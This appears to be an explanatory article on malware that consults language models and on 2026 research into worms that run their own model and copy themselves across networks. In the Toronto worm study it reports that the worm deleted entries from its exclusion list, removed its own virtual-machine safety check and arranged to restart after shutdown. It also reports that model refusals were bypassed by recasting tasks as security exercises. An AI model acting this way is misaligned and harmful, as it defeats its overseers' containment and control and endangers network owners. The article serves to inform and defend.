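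Other programs seem to be at an earlier stage. PROMPTFLUX was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to avoid detection, and one version was meant to do this every hour. It also tries to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders, which makes it an attempted worm. Google judged in November 2025 that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had added HONESTCUE, which gets code from Gemini to download and run further malware. Google thinks a single person or small group is probably still testing HONESTCUE.

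PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET first identified, gives the model more to do than PromptLock does. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the malware sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and a goal, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes to make. ESET initially found that the malware used this to keep itself open in the list of recent apps, but Google thinks its makers designed it for other goals too. PROMPTSPY's operators also keep far more control than PromptLock's, since they can restart it remotely and switch it to new servers or Gemini keys if defenders block the old ones. Google disabled the assets behind it and found no apps containing it in its official store.

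CLOSEDQUORUM comes closest to PromptLock in how much it leaves to models. Cisco Talos, the security research group that found it, describes it in TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). It steals passwords and cryptocurrency, and consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. It has no built-in way for a person to give it commands once it is running. If one provider cuts it off, it can still use the other three, so a single company can't stop it as easily as Google could stop malware that relied on Gemini alone. Talos could not establish whether anyone had used it against real targets.

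Malware of this kind still seems rare. Ryan Fetterman of Talos expected a boom after LAMEHUG, but about a year later he could find only about nine named families, some of them research prototypes. A new search tool then found about 20 more samples.

Attackers have begun to run AI agents themselves instead of putting instructions for a model inside malware. CyberInsider describes a case from Google's third-quarter 2026 report in which a criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly deploying such systems. An attacker who runs the agents can presumably stop or redirect them, whereas PromptLock's design mostly doesn't allow this.

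## Network worms that run their own language model

Defenders can stop PromptLock by cutting its connection to the model. In 2026, three research groups tested whether malware could avoid that weakness by running a model on the machines it captures. The most elaborate result is the Toronto worm, which Guan and colleagues described in June.

### How the Toronto worm works

The Toronto worm examines each machine and has a language model work out an attack for it, whereas WannaCry used the same attack code everywhere. The attack might use an old flaw in Windows, a badly configured website or a password the worm found on another machine. If the attack fails, the model receives the result and can try something else. Once the worm controls a machine, it installs a copy of itself, which looks for more targets.

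The worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Models of this size often lose track of long tasks and make mistakes in code. Guan and colleagues compensated by surrounding the model with software that splits an attack into stages, records what has failed and supplies technical notes when relevant. Ready-made tools do much of the copying. The researchers argue that earlier evaluations underrated small models by testing them without this kind of support.

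Most computers don't have a GPU with enough memory for the model, so the worm is designed to install it on captured machines that do. Copies on weaker devices, such as a camera or a printer, send their requests to those machines. The copies also share the passwords they find and divide up the targets.

### Fifteen runs on a vulnerable network

Guan and colleagues built a mock company network of 33 virtual machines, simulated computers running on the laboratory's servers. They gave every machine at least one weakness of a kind that real attackers exploit. In each of 15 trials, they released one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days.

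On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long. The machines it took over made up 70% of the 33-machine network. The paper gives this share as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the right weakness and picked a suitable technique but then made a mistake in the attack code or its settings. Another copy of the worm could try again later and might not repeat the mistake, whereas WannaCry would have gained nothing by running the same code again on a patched computer. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.56³ = 82% of the time.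 The attempts clearly weren't independent, since about ten machines on average had still not been taken over after a week, but retrying helps explain how the worm captured most of the network.

The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Faster chips and more efficient models would shorten this time.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers gave the worm public information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could therefore start using a new flaw without its author writing new attack code. Human attackers are also quick, and were exploiting one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure.

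### What the test left out

None of the machines ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. On a real network, the worm would have to find the few weak machines among many well-protected ones while security staff watched for it. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out features for concealment. The results are good evidence that the worm can attack a machine with a known type of weakness, but they give little indication of how far it would get in a well-run company.

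The main runs also did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. The team had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so it put the GPUs in a shared pool outside the test network. Copies of the worm sent their requests to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. Switching off that machine would presumably have cut every copy off from the model. Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point of failure. That is true of its design, but these runs could not confirm it in practice.

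The team separately tested whether the worm could install the model on the network's five GPU machines. The worm started with administrator access, so it did not have to break in. In 68.8% of 32 attempts, it installed the model, got it running and launched a copy of itself. When a copy could rely on the shared pool instead, the launch succeeded 93.8% of the time.

### Palisade's chain of four servers

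The research organisation Palisade combined these steps in an experiment published a month before the Toronto worm. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a web server, copy its own model and software there and run them. They used several versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models.

In the longest test, the researchers started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on a server in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. The new copy then broke into a server in Finland, and the copy there broke into one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped it.

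These copies ran their own model at every step, but they had much easier targets than a real attacker would. The researchers told the agent where to find the next server. Each server had a suitable GPU, no defences and one simple flaw, and exposed login details that real websites rarely reveal. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers that have a GPU.

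Despite the one successful chain, replication usually failed in repeated tests. The same 27-billion-parameter model produced a working copy on the first server in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task. A larger Qwen model's success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts, on average, to produce another. As with the Toronto worm, spread would depend on having many chances to retry.

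Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. The Claude models had to copy Qwen because they had no access to their own parameters. Among the open-weight models, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen never succeeded, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 13% of runs. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues had earlier tested five leading models on the separate skills that self-replication requires. They found no credible threat at the time, but they did find that the models were improving rapidly. A current open-weight model would probably also do better than the Toronto worm's 44%.

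Refusals slowed some of these models but were easy to get round. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first server, but rewording the task as a security exercise could get past these refusals. The owner of an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

### Containing a worm that edits itself

Whoever launches the Toronto worm chooses the first machine, and the worm then attacks whatever it can reach. Its goal in the experiments was to capture as many machines as possible. Guan and colleagues gave it a list of addresses to leave alone, such as machines they might use for monitoring. At times, the worm found the list and deleted the address it was about to attack. Stuxnet's expiry date was safer from this kind of change because no part of Stuxnet could decide to edit it.

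The worm also removed a safeguard in its own code, a check that it was running inside a virtual machine, which was meant to prevent anyone from accidentally launching it outside the laboratory. A fault in the check stopped new copies from starting on some systems, and several times the parent copy read the error message, found the check and removed it. In two other runs, the worm arranged for a copy to restart if someone shut it down, although nobody had asked for this. The model need not have had any aim of its own to do these things, because it treated the safety check like any other software problem that blocked its task.

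One accident showed how hard such a worm could be to stop. The team mistakenly packed a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code, and the copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again. The researchers owned every machine on the network and knew exactly how many there were, advantages that an attacker trying to stop a real worm would not have. They left this run out of their results.

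Because the worm could change anything on a machine it controlled, Guan and colleagues enforced containment from outside the virtual machines. The host computers blocked outgoing traffic by default. When a copy tried to download software, a separate server supplied files saved beforehand, so the worm seemed to have internet access. Further rules blocked outgoing connections from the laboratory's own servers, and an automatic monitor restored any rule that failed.

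No copy of the worm escaped. A later review found a small gap that would have let a copy send one-way messages to a few laboratory services, but not open an ordinary connection. To get out, the worm would have needed an unknown flaw in the software or hardware that isolates virtual machines. The researchers recommend that independent reviewers assess the containment plans for experiments like this.

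An attacker can't copy this arrangement because it requires control of the network around the worm, and the victims have that control.

### What still stops it

No AI company can cut off the Toronto worm, but network owners can limit it. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing a network into segments, so that a captured machine can reach only a few others, and requiring fresh authorisation for each connection. Owners can also patch the published flaws and correct the poor configuration that the worm used, though no single patch would stop it everywhere.

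The prototype also left obvious traces, such as unusual connections and the same passwords appearing on many machines. Monitoring software could look for these, although a criminal's version of the worm would probably try to hide them.

The shortage of GPUs may be the biggest obstacle. Five of the 33 machines in the test counted as GPU machines, probably a far higher share than in an ordinary office. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years and that most have enough memory for the model. But many of these are presumably in cloud companies' data centres, which have better security than the test network had. If a victim's network has no suitable GPU, the worm must send its requests to a machine outside, and defenders can block that connection, as they can with PromptLock.

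### Decisions about publication

Guan and colleagues withheld the name of the model, most details of its tools and much of the software that guides it. Before publishing, they consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. The university is setting up a process to vet researchers who apply for access to the worm. The team plans to release the test network openly so others can try defences on it.

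Air and colleagues, by contrast, published their prompts, set-up scripts and experiment records, so other researchers can check the results. The material may be of limited use to criminals because the agents' targets were so simple. Outsiders can't yet check how much of the Toronto worm's success came from the model and how much from its unpublished tools.

### Small models on household devices

The need for GPUs would be less of an obstacle if a worm could run its model on the cheap processors in household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, and concluded in October that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

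The researchers tested the parts of the process separately. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. In another, they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No box had enough memory to hold the model alone, but together they produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, writing 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, so an attack that needs hundreds of answers from the model could take weeks.

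The last experiment tested the whole copying process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Smaller models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, which is about 25 times as many as the largest of the smaller models.

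Two features of this test made copying easier. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, and the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Anthropic discloses both in its post and treats the success rate as an upper bound.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, the worm would spread slowly, and the number of infected devices would double every few days. If the number doubled every three days, the worm would take about two months to spread from one device to a million. Cleaning it up could also take a long time, because it would have no central server to switch off and few people check their TV box for malware.

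### Are the warnings overstated?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, thinks the Anthropic study shows very little. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target devices needed no password. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate the claim in its headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* made similar criticisms, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

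Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Kurtzer, though its post had already disclosed the lack of a login. He is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across household devices. But Zhou and Freeman predicted only that this might soon be possible, so the dispute is over how much a simplified test supports that forecast. Kurtzer's point about passwords doesn't apply to the Toronto worm or Palisade's agents, which had to break into their targets.

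His complaint that the agents followed instructions to spread matters for the worry that an AI system might escape on its own initiative, but much less for malware, since a criminal would give the same instructions. Air and colleagues treat the two cases separately and measured only whether models can copy themselves. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that no models tried to do so unprompted in its tests.

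Another objection is that language models are too big to spread unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says that copying a full model is very different from copying a small worm, and considers it infeasible for a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests was about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size should stand out on most office networks. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, which are also the most likely to own suitable GPUs. They add that smaller models are improving quickly. Watkins's argument is strong for the most powerful models, but the Toronto worm worked with a model that fits on one GPU.

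Guan and colleagues accept that planted weaknesses and missing defences limit what their prototype shows, but argue that the type of threat is real regardless. That is a reasonable claim about what is possible, but how much damage such a worm would do depends largely on the defences that the test left out.

Some critics also doubt that the danger is new. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems. Zhou and Freeman themselves describe AI replication as a longstanding concern. Guan and colleagues reply to a version of this objection by comparing their worm with existing tools that automatically try many known attacks. Those tools use attacks prepared in advance, whereas the worm can devise one from what it finds on a machine.

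The Toronto researchers are less convincing when they write that nobody had previously demonstrated a worm that combined this kind of reasoning with self-replication and captured computing power, because Palisade's chain had all three a month earlier. The Toronto worm did have more varied targets, including Windows and Linux machines and imitation household devices, and it started with no information about any of them.
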